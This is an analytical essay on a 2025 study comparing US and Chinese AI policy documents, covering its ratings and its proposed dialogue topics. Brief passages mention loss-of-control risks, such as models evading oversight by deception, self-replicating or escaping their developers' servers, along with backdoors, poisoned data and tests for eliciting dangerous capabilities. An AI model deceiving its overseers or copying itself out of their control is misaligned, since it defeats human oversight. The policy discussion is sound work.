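# "Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance" (2025): its comparison of policy documents and its proposed dialogue topics

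## How the study came about and how it was done, 2023 to 2024

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares American and Chinese policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Saad Siddiqui and Lujain Ibrahim wrote it with Stephen Clare, Jeffrey Ding, Kristy Loke, Marianne Lu, Conor McGlynn and Aris Richardson. They read 44 documents from the two countries and looked for risks that worry both sides and ways of governing AI that both favour. They concluded that the two countries have a good deal in common despite their rivalry, such as concern about the reliability and transparency of AI systems. They also proposed topics that officials, companies and scholars from both countries could usefully discuss.

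The study exists in two versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, at the University of Oxford, released the first on 20 January 2025 as a policy paper, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues. The second passed peer review and appeared in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. "Safety" in the first title became "risks" in the second, and Ibrahim moved from sixth author to second. The policy paper makes four recommendations, addressed variously to governments, companies, industry consortia and the organisers of unofficial talks. It also leaves out topics that either government would find too sensitive or that touch existing disputes between the two. The conference version sets out the method, with tables that count the documents and give the criteria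 for rating agreement.

### Talks between the two countries up to the end of 2024

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I dialogue. In Track II dialogue, scholars, scientists, former officials or company staff from different countries meet as private individuals. They can speak more freely than diplomats but cannot commit their governments to anything.

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to identify shared risks and build policies in response, but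 they took on no specific duties and accepted that approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

A few days before the summit, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (the Biden AI order). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without going to Congress. Under this one, companies training the largest models, those needing more than 10^26 computing operations, had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. Biden also told the government's standards institute to write guidelines for such testing, and the Commerce Department to write guidance on marking AI-made content. Other parts dealt with discrimination, privacy,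 the effects of AI on workers and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The order became the study's main American source, and President Donald Trump rescinded it on the day the policy paper came out.

Official talks on AI grew out of a meeting between Biden and President Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco, later in November 2023. The two leaders agreed that government experts should meet, and the experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American delegates from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. It lists Chinese delegates from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. It lists nobody from either country's defence ministry.

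Both governments called the discussion constructive, but their separate accounts of the day were rather different. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, without explaining what misuse they meant. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure", according to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). China had long objected to American export controls on the advanced chips that AI developers need. Neither government announced an agreement. Two years later, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, wrote that previous dialogues "ended in failure".

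The one concrete result before Biden left office was a statement on nuclear weapons. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, he and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary of the meeting echoed the point, as the news site Asia Financial noted. The United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons, but China had made no such pledge. Paul Scharre, a specialist on military AI, had called strict human control "a low bar to clear" when Keaten (2024) interviewed him for *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the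 White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

In the policy paper, Siddiqui and colleagues describe the outcome as an agreement "to limit the integration of AI into control systems for nuclear weapons". That is stronger than what the leaders affirmed, which covers only the decision to use the weapons. Under the leaders' statement, either country could still put AI into early-warning or communications systems, which are also part of nuclear command and control.

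Unofficial talks multiplied over the same period. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior AI scientists from China and the West. The first took place in England in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants called for "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, records that some people from Chinese companies also signed the Beijing statement. Siddiqui, the study's first author, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, and so has a professional interest in the kind of dialogue the study recommends, though its recommendations go well beyond Track II.

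### The premise that rivals can cooperate on safety

Siddiqui and colleagues start from the premise that two powers can compete and still cooperate on safety. Their example is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. American engineers developed it, and the United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Sharing it made sense because a rogue Soviet officer with a working warhead threatened American cities too, and the lock did not increase the warhead's range or explosive power.

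It is less clear that AI safety techniques resemble locks in this respect, because a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, and a developer who trusts a system will deploy it sooner and more widely. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses the same Cold War case but is more cautious about technical cooperation. RAND worries about a "seatbelt-and-brakes" effect, in which good brakes make a car safer but also let its driver go faster. It sees less risk in nontechnical subjects, such as frameworks for managing risk or the experience of setting up a government safety institute. IAPS also warns that participants in Track II meetings may spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or reveal more than they meant to about what their own side's systems can do.

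Comparing documents can show that both countries care about a subject, which gives them a starting point for talks, but it cannot settle this dispute. It does not show whether talks would help one side more than the other, and for some topics, such as adversarial testing, that may determine whether a government agrees to talk at all.

### Choosing the documents

The authors collected their documents in April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks. They found some through Digital Policy Alert, a public database that tracks what governments do about the digital economy, and others through a 2023 report on the state of AI safety in China by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and follows Chinese policy closely. The rest were papers that AI companies had published about their own practices.

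Several rules governed what went in:

- The documents had to be national in scope, which rules out the laws of American states and of Chinese provinces and cities.
- Most had to date from 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT had pushed governments to deal with general-purpose AI.
- International declarations stayed out, so the Bletchley Declaration counts for nothing in the ratings.
- Two Chinese draft laws went in, although neither had legal force.

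Leaving out the international declarations is sensible. Any text that both governments have signed will show agreement, and diplomats often reach that agreement by choosing vague words. Documents written for a domestic audience are better evidence of what each side wants when it is not negotiating with the other. The draft laws show what Chinese lawyers and officials were discussing, which is useful for choosing dialogue topics, but they are weaker evidence of a settled position than regulations in force.

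The April cut-off also matters because it excluded documents issued later in 2024. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a broad framework for AI safety governance in September, and Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October. Both appeared before the policy paper did.

### From passages to ratings

The authors read the documents line by line in the original languages and extracted each passage about a risk from AI or a way of governing it. Reading the originals avoids a common source of error, since the Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and a translator's choice between them can create or hide an agreement.

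They then sorted the passages into categories adapted from the scheme used by AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI governance documents, whose staff label laws and policies by the risks they address and the measures they contain. Shared categories make it possible to compare an American order with a Chinese standard even where their wording has little in common.

In the last step, the authors rated the overlap between the two countries' documents on each risk and each governance approach as strong, moderate or weak, using written criteria for the three grades. The ratings require judgement however careful the criteria are. For example, a Chinese regulation might require companies to label synthetic video, while an American order might direct an agency to write guidance on digital watermarks. Both passages belong under content provenance, the practice of marking where a piece of content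 came from and whether AI made it, but the authors would still have to decide how close a legal duty is to a request for guidance.

### A government on one side, many firms on the other

The collection is lopsided, as the counts of documents and of coded passages (the authors call them quotes) show.

| Country | Documents | Quotes | Quotes by type of issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30 | 241 | 115 from companies (48%), 126 from all other issuers (52%) |
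| United States | 14 | 189 | 161 from the executive branch (85%), 28 from all other issuers (15%) |
| Total | 44 | 430 | |

Of the 44 documents, 30 are Chinese and 14 American, but the Chinese documents supply only 56% of the quotes. The American documents yielded an average of 13.5 quotes each, and the Chinese ones 8. This fits how the two countries were making policy at the time. Biden had put much of American AI policy into one very long executive order, while in China several regulators, ministries and committees each issued their own texts. An equal number of documents would not have made the comparison fairer, so the imbalance is a weak objection.

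The imbalance in who issued the documents is more serious. About 85% of the American quotes come from the executive branch, while nearly half of the Chinese quotes come from companies. American companies can account for at most 28 quotes, and Chinese companies contribute at least four times as many. The study therefore largely compares the Biden administration with a mix of Chinese officials and companies.

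Including companies in the comparison makes sense because they build and test the models, and by early 2024 much of the safety practice for the most advanced systems was voluntary company policy. Two of the policy paper's four recommendations also call on companies or industry consortia to take part in talks, which requires knowing what companies think. Chinese companies also work under close state supervision, so their published principles tend to follow official priorities.

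A company paper does not commit anyone in government, and a firm may publish one to reassure customers or please a regulator. When an American order and a Chinese company's white paper both favour testing models before release, the agreement is between a regulator in one country and a regulated business in the other. That may be enough for a meeting of engineers, but it is weak support for a Track I dialogue, where the Chinese government itself would have to hold the position. The American quotes also have a limit, because they come largely from the executive branch and record one administration's views, which could change with an election.

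The overlap could be rated again without the company material on either side, which would leave 126 Chinese quotes and at least 161 American ones, plenty for a new rating. A topic whose overlap stayed strong would be a much safer choice for official talks than one whose overlap depended on the firms.

### Agreement between the coders

Researchers who sort texts into categories usually want to know whether someone else would have sorted them the same way. The standard method is to have two people code the same material separately and then calculate how far they agree beyond what luck would produce. One common measure is Cohen's kappa:

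κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items the two coders agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters a great deal with only three grades. Two imaginary raters who agree on 70% of topics would have a kappa of 0.55 if both used "strong", "moderate" and "weak" equally often, because chance alone would produce agreement on a third of the topics. If both instead called 70% of the topics "moderate" and divided the rest evenly between the other two grades, chance would produce agreement on 53.5%. Kappa would then drop to 0.35, making the raters a good deal less reliable despite the same raw agreement.

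Siddiqui and colleagues do not report how often their raters agreed. Two authors rated each overlap and settled their disagreements by discussion. Many qualitative researchers work this way and argue that talking through a hard case produces a better answer than averaging two hasty ones. Discussion does catch slips and careless readings, but it doesn't show how uncertain the ratings are. Readers can't tell whether the two raters first disagreed about one topic in twenty, which would make the grades reliable, or one in three, which would make the distinction between "strong" and "moderate" nearly meaningless. Discussion can also hide deference, when one rater gives way to a more senior or more confident colleague.

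Both raters also knew from the originals which country each passage came from, and both were working on a project whose stated purpose was to find common ground. That gives some reason to suspect that they scored doubtful cases too high, although nothing in the paper shows that they did. An outside team could check by coding the same material again.

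## Where the documents agreed and where they differed

Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap between the US and Chinese documents on two of eight kinds of risk, moderate overlap on five and weak overlap on one. They also found strong overlap on two approaches to governing AI and moderate overlap on several more. The ratings describe what the two sides had written by April 2024.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
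|---|---|---|
| Strong | User transparency; reliability | Using AI for safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Robustness; bias; interpretability; dangerous capabilities; cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; content labelling; licensing or registration; governance development |
| Weak | Privacy | Remaining categories, which the authors list without discussion |

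The study's summary table omits "governance development", the drafting of further rules and standards, although the authors treat it as moderate in their text. The table also has "watermarking" where the text has the broader "technical solutions". These are small slips. The authors also do not discuss the categories they rated weak, which is a bigger problem because readers cannot see why those categories fell short.

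### The two strong risks

User transparency concerns what people can find out about an AI system they are using. The American standards institute, NIST, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. It treats a system as transparent to the extent that its users can get information about it and its outputs. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is more practical. It requires providers to state prominently, for example on their homepage, whom the service suits and what it is for, and to tell users about its limitations, the models and algorithms behind it, and the personal information it collects. Chinese companies assess themselves against these requirements when they file a service with the regulator, which gives the requirements more force than NIST's framework. But the two bodies want much the same thing, so the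 strong rating looks right.

NIST and TC260 use "reliability" differently. NIST uses the engineering definition, in which a reliable system does what it should, without failing, for a given time and under given conditions. TC260 uses the word for output that is sensibly formatted and helpful. Its list of risks describes unreliable content as content that has no gross errors but "cannot help the user".

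The committee's accuracy requirement is closer to NIST's concern. Providers must reduce errors and bring output into line with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", though NIST has no counterpart to the "mainstream perception" part. They must also add protections suited to the risk when a service is used in medicine, finance, automatic control or critical infrastructure. These rules show that Chinese standard-setters, like their American counterparts, worry about AI failing where failure could do serious harm. The strong rating is therefore defensible, but the documents' use of the same word is weak evidence for it.

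### Robustness, bias, interpretability and cybersecurity

NIST calls a system robust if it keeps performing well in varied circumstances, including uses its designers did not foresee. By that definition, a driverless car that misreads a road sign because of snow has a robustness problem. TC260 focuses mainly on deliberate attacks, and requires providers to watch for malicious inputs and audit their code for vulnerabilities. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the country's main science funding body had similar priorities in its 2024 call for research on AI safety, which focused on poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and inputs designed to fool a model. Experts in both countries would recognise the problem if someone put a sticker on a road sign to fool a driverless car.

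Both governments object to discrimination, but Biden's order dealt largely with decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home, a public benefit or parole, while TC260 concentrates on what a model writes. TC260 names eight grounds of discrimination, including ethnicity, belief, region of origin, gender and health, plus a catch-all for others, and providers must test for each. A hiring system that produces no offensive text but marks down women would be an obvious target for the American agencies, but the Chinese test questions might well miss it. However, Chinese regulators' 2023 rules on generative AI also forbid discrimination in designing algorithms and choosing training data.

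Interpretability, the ability to understand why a model produced a given output, has high-level support in both countries. AI Safety in China reported that foreign minister Wang Yi named it among the conditions for safe AI at a press briefing in March 2024. NIST distinguishes explaining how a system reached a result from interpreting what the result means for the person using it. The agreement is mostly about the goal, since neither NIST nor TC260 sets a level that a model must reach, and Concordia AI found less work on interpretability than on other subjects in the Chinese papers it collected on the safety of advanced models from April 2023 to May 2024.

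On cybersecurity, which covers attacks on AI systems themselves, the most useful finding is that both sides worry about theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. Biden required developers of the largest models to report who held the weights and how they protected them. TC260 requires companies to train models on separate systems from those that run them for customers, to prevent "data leakage and improper access". The committee does not mention weights in that rule, but the separation would make them harder to steal.

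The Chinese requirements on hardware reflect a concern that the two countries share but that also divides them. Companies must assess the supply chain behind their chips and software, paying particular attention to "supply continuity and stability". In 2024, the obvious threat to a Chinese company's supply of advanced chips was American export controls.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The study's "dangerous capabilities" category covers abilities of an AI system that could threaten national security. Chemical and biological weapons best illustrate what a moderate rating can mean, because both countries' documents mention them but address different questions.

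Biden's order singled out models that could pose a serious risk by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use such weapons. That is a question about how much the model adds, which researchers often call uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

P is the probability that an attacker succeeds, and an attacker without the model still has textbooks, search engines and any help they can pay for. To estimate uplift, a tester needs a comparison, for instance between two groups of novices who plan the same task, one with the model and one without. The order also required developers of models trained mainly on biological sequence data to report at 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

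CAICT, a state-linked Chinese think tank that tests AI models, classifies hazardous chemicals as prohibited content, so a tester only needs to ask the model about them and read whether it refuses. This test can give a different result from one that measures uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. A model that repeats a chemical recipe from an old textbook fails the content test, although the uplift is close to zero because the attacker could have read the book. Advice on why a laboratory procedure keeps failing might help an attacker a great deal while containing nothing that a filter recognises.

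TC260 came closer to the American concern. It told companies in its general provisions to focus on security risks such as the use of generative AI to "write malware or create biological or chemical weapons". But this had little effect on what companies had to test. The appendix lists 31 risks, and each company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them. The list includes subversion, pornography, defamation and unfair competition, but has no item on weapons. A company could put weapons questions under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but the committee did not require it to. AI Safety in China judged at the time that the document was mainly aimed at social stability and content moderation, and left open whether later standards would add tests for biological misuse.

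In May 2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published *Cybersecurity Technology*, a draft national standard based on the February document. It keeps the 31 content risks but drops the sentence on weapons and malware, which had been the clearest official Chinese statement on the subject. The drafters gave no reason. They may have thought that a general warning did not belong in a standard against which companies are checked, so the deletion does not show that Chinese officials had stopped worrying.

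The overlap is "moderate" because both sides' documents address the danger, but in different ways. The American order was about the ability an attacker would gain, while the Chinese tests were about forbidden text.

The rating may also understate how much Chinese experts share American concerns. In January 2024 Zhang Ruiqing, a researcher at a think tank under China's cabinet, published an article on how language models could make it easier for non-experts to misuse biology. Zhang also argued that specialised biological design tools could make the resulting harm worse, which is almost exactly the American argument. AI Safety in China called the article one of the first in-depth analyses of the subject by a Chinese expert, but the study didn't compare documents of this kind. It also largely left out Chinese research on testing models, where Concordia AI found growing attention to chemical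 and biological misuse. Scientists from the two countries probably had more than moderate common ground for a meeting, but regulators may have had less, given what the Chinese side actually tested.

### Cyberattacks, persuasion and loss of control

The documents differed in the same way on the other dangerous capabilities. On cyberattacks, Biden's order addressed models that could automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities across many targets. TC260 mentioned malware in a single phrase, and CAICT discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks in a 2023 report on governing large models. Here, at least, both sides had the same kind of harm in mind, although the Americans described the capability in much more detail.

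The documents differ more deeply on persuasion. American testers wanted to know how well a model could influence people or events, whatever the cause. China's rules are largely about what the message says. TC260's list of risks starts with incitement to "subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system", and also includes separatism and harm to the country's image. A model that wrote highly persuasive government propaganda would pass the Chinese test but be a concern under the American approach. This difference would come up early in talks on AI and mass manipulation.

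The US and Chinese documents use surprisingly similar wording on loss of control. Biden's order covered models that could evade human oversight through deception, and asked about tests for self-replication. TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". This warning was in the same sentence as the warning about weapons, and both were removed in May.

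CAICT did test related subjects. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the study. (English translations differ on whether the models are appealing for power or for rights.) Such questions can test whether a model expresses hostile or power-seeking attitudes, but not whether it could copy itself to another computer if it tried, which was the American question. Later rounds of the benchmark covered less ground, according to ChinAI.

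### The weak rating for privacy

The rating for privacy is puzzling because both governments cared about it. TC260 requires companies to get people's consent before training on their personal information, and separate consent for sensitive data. Companies must also let users keep their conversations out of training, preferably within four clicks of the main screen. Biden's order directed agencies to review the personal data they buy from commercial brokers and to develop guidance on techniques that let analysts use data without exposing individuals.

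The remedies do differ. China had a national law on personal information and the United States did not, and Biden's order could bind agencies far more easily than companies. But the authors rated bias as moderate despite differences of that size. Without an explanation, it is hard to tell whether they found a real difference in what each side feared or were counting a difference in law.

### Convening and using AI for safety

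The governance ratings depend even more on who wrote the documents. "Convening" means bringing companies, academics and others together to shape policy. There is good evidence that the United States does this. Biden told the Commerce Department to consult companies, academics and civil society about models whose weights anyone can download, and the Department of Homeland Security to set up an advisory board with outside experts.

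The Chinese evidence comes largely from two draft laws written by scholars and from lists of the organisations that drafted technical standards. A group led by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law published one draft law in March 2024, and scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the other. Any recommendation in these drafts that officials consult widely shows what the scholars want, not necessarily what the government plans. The timetable for an official AI law was still unclear, according to AI Safety in China.

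The lists of drafters are somewhat better evidence, since they record who took part. TC260 names 35 organisations behind its February document, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, the start-up Zhipu, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Chinese officials clearly draw on companies and universities when they write standards. But the list includes no consumer group or campaigning organisation, and it does not show whose views prevailed. The overlap is strong if "stakeholders" means industry and academia, but "moderate" would have been a safer rating if the term includes the independent groups that Biden also told officials to consult.

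"Using AI for safety" has a similar weakness. Biden ordered a pilot project in which agencies would use AI to find and repair vulnerabilities in government software. The Chinese evidence comes largely from company papers, and companies that sell AI have an obvious reason to recommend it as a remedy. Some official Chinese support comes from TC260, which expects companies to filter training data and check chatbot output with models that classify text automatically, though mostly to catch illegal or politically unwelcome content.

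The word *anquan* adds to the difficulty because it can mean either "safety" or "security". Georgetown's translators used "safety" in the title of the February document, while the drafters' English title uses "security". AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* noted that in July 2024 the Communist Party's official translators chose "safety" for a major policy decision that mentioned AI, where some earlier official translations had used "security". When a Chinese counterpart recommends using AI for *anquan*, it would help an American to ask whether that means repairing software, preventing accidents or removing online posts.

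### Testing, audits and labels

Siddiqui and colleagues concede that similar language can hide different practices, and testing is an example. Both governments wanted developers to evaluate their models. TC260 set numerical pass marks. In one check, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of the listed risks. In another, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit is sensible because a model could otherwise pass this check by refusing everything.

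Pass marks of this kind suit content moderation, where regulators may tolerate a small share of bad answers, but they are a poor way to look for dangerous capabilities. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, though even one answer that enabled someone to build a weapon would be too many. American evaluators of dangerous capabilities try to find the most a model can do, which an average does not measure. Experts from the two countries could agree that evaluations matter and then discover that their tests measure different things.

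Adversarial testing has the same problem. Biden envisioned testers who would search for flaws nobody had listed beforehand and change tactics as they learned. The Chinese standard relies on a prepared bank of questions, which companies must update at least once a month. Some of those questions may be designed to trick a model, but a company can meet the standard without letting anyone improvise an attack.

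China and the United States were similarly open to outside audits but reluctant to require them. TC260 lets companies assess themselves or hire a third party. Zhang Linghan's draft law would have required yearly safety testing of "critical" AI systems, according to AI Safety in China, but it was only a proposal. In the United States, seven leading companies promised the White House in July 2023 that independent experts would do some of the testing before release, but Biden's reporting rules did not require developers to use an independent auditor.

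Labelling of AI-made content comes closest to a shared practice, although Chinese providers had a legal duty to label synthetic images and video, which TC260 repeats, while Biden had only ordered guidance. The seven American companies had also promised to develop watermarks. The "moderate" rating seems fair, though perhaps a little harsh, since engineers trying to make a hidden mark survive cropping or compression face the same problem whether or not the law requires the mark.

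### A computing threshold and a filing system

The study puts licensing, registration and certification into one category, and this conceals a large difference in what each government wanted to know. Biden's order started from the scale of training, with its general threshold of 10^26 computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a language model at six times the number of its parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens:

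6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

Probably no model on the market in early 2024 had used that much. The order was meant for the next generation of models. Developers had to report while they were training a model or planning to, before its release, but they didn't need permission to proceed.

In China, companies must file a generative AI service and submit a safety assessment if it is open to the public and could influence opinion or mobilise people, whatever the size of the model. If they build on another company's model, TC260 requires that model to be on file too. By mid-2025, the resulting register listed 3,739 generative AI tools, according to an analysis by the consultancy Trivium.

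The two systems would have covered almost entirely different things. A small Chinese chatbot with a few thousand users had to go through filing, but its American equivalent was far below the reporting threshold. A company that trained an enormous model only for its own researchers would have had to report it in the United States, but could have been exempt from the Chinese system because it had no public service to file.

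The scholars' draft laws were closer to the American idea. Zhang Linghan's group proposed registration for foundation models above a certain scale of computing, parameters or use, though AI Safety in China noted that the group left the figure blank. The group also exempted free, open-source models. According to AI Safety in China, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft would have gone further than Biden did by creating a licensing system for high-risk applications.

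## The dialogue topics proposed in 2025 and other ways of choosing them

Siddiqui and colleagues made four recommendations, one for each kind of forum where Americans and Chinese could meet.

| Forum | Topics | Overlap behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Official talks (Track I) | Testing for dangerous capabilities; red lines; keeping advanced AI from non-state actors | Moderate |
| Standards bodies | Reliability, robustness and adversarial testing of commercial products | Strong on reliability, moderate on the rest |
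| Industry consortia | Content provenance | Moderate |
| Track II | Computing thresholds; model registration; using AI to make AI safer | Strong on using AI for safety, moderate on licensing and registration |

The official talks would build on the dialogue that began in Geneva. Officials would compare how they test models for dangerous capabilities, try to agree on red lines like those that scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024, and discuss how to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Testing suits governments because a serious test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon requires knowledge that governments keep secret, which probably also makes testing the riskiest subject on the list.

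The standards talks could take place in the International Organization for Standardization or in a new body. Siddiqui and colleagues confine them to the safety of commercial products. That makes sense, because military drones also need to be reliable, and neither country wants to improve the other's. But the restriction is hard to maintain, since a good method for finding flaws in a commercial image classifier will also find them in a military one.

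The obvious forum for discussing provenance is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that publishes a technical specification for marking images, video and other files. Software that follows it attaches a record of the file's origin and editing history, then signs the record cryptographically. Another program can check the signature and detect later tampering with the file or the record. The signature does not prove a picture is truthful, and anyone can remove the record. The scheme works across borders only if software in both countries writes and reads the same kind of record. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that industry groups either admit Chinese companies to their existing discussions or set up a separate track with them.

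The Track II topics are the least settled. Track II is a suitable forum for discussing computing thresholds because much of the Chinese support for them came from scholars' draft laws, and scholars typically attend Track II meetings.

### From common ground to a recommendation

Choosing topics by the overlap ratings alone would have produced a different list. The most ambitious proposal, official talks on dangerous capabilities, is in an area of moderate overlap, while user transparency and convening, two of the four areas of strong overlap, have no recommendation of their own. There are decent reasons to leave those two out. Each country can require its chatbots to tell users about their limitations whatever the other does, so talks would add little. Convening is more a way of making policy than a subject for discussion, and all four recommendations already involve it.

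Siddiqui and colleagues also considered how sensitive each topic was, whether a suitable forum existed and what Track II meetings had already achieved. Their sensitivity criterion is hard to follow, because they dropped topics tied to existing disputes but kept tests for biological and cyber capabilities. Few subjects in AI touch national security more directly than those tests.

The authors acknowledge that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. A simple formula shows why:

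V = p × b − c

The value of talking about a topic (V) depends on the chance that talks make progress (p), the benefit if they do (b), and the losses from talking (c), such as leaked secrets or concessions made to get a meeting. Agreement between documents is some evidence about p but almost none about b or c. Suppose one topic has a 60% chance of progress and a benefit of 1, and another has a 10% chance and a benefit of 10. If the losses are equal, the second topic is worth more because its expected benefit is 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the first, even though talks on it will probably fail.

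Disagreement can also be a reason to talk. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has none and race harder. He sees dialogue as a way to explain rules that are "often wildly misunderstood from afar". A search for common ground will tend to miss subjects on which the two sides disagree or misunderstand each other.

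### A poll of former officials and AI safety experts

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate twelve dialogue topics, and the newsletter ChinaTalk published his results in September 2026. Seven of the experts were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six came from Track II and AI safety work. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 on the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and again on its importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues' policy paper.

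Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics led:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI models could enable
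- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk, including the subject of the 2024 Biden–Xi statement

This is good support for the proposed official talks, which cover many of the same topics. But Siddiqui and colleagues left the use of AI for safety to Track II, while the former officials thought one version of it was among the most workable topics for governments. None of the four recommendations is about nuclear command, even though the two countries had reached some agreement on it.

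The former officials had also seen talks fail for reasons that would not appear in any AI policy document. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident the next year, the Chinese military did not take a call from the American defence secretary, although the two countries had set up a telephone line for such a crisis.

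The poll is small, and Kimmel recruited the panel through his own contacts and their referrals. If one of the seven officials changed a score from 1 to 5, the group's average would rise by almost 0.6 points, which could easily reorder topics with similar scores. All seven officials were American, so their feasibility ratings are partly guesses about Beijing.

### Screening topics for leaks

In their May 2024 IAPS brief on Track II topics, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams focused on the downsides of dialogue and looked for topics with little risk of leaks. They judged that red lines, lessons from regulation, developers' best practices and ways to stop dangerous AI spreading to third countries met this criterion.

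Guest and Williams would let experts share technical details of tests for "evasive" capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server outside its developer's control, but they left out tests for offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build biological weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues' recommendation does not make this distinction. To test for a capability, an evaluator has to try hard to bring it out, with clever prompts or extra training, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the evaluator gave up too soon. A description of a good test therefore partly explains how to produce the capability. A rival could use an explanation of how to get weapons advice from a model, but it is harder to see what the rival would gain from knowing how to make a model escape its operators.

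This conflicts with the proposal for government talks on dangerous capabilities, but only partly, because the IAPS brief is about unofficial meetings and governments can decide beforehand what their delegates may disclose. Still, an official who explains how to get weapons knowledge out of a model teaches the other side as much as a scientist would. Officials could more safely discuss who does the testing, when, and what happens after a bad result. Even that reveals something, because, as Guest and Williams point out, others who learn that a developer has started testing for a capability may conclude that its models could have it.

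Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered a wider range of risks. They asked whether joint work would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. Of the four areas they examined, they judged verification and shared protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

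Verification is easier than evaluation because it checks an existing claim rather than uncovering something new. An inspector might confirm that a developer trained a given model on a given dataset without learning anything else about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre might notice how its owners protect it, and a country that helps design a checking tool might hide a flaw in the tool that lets the country cheat.

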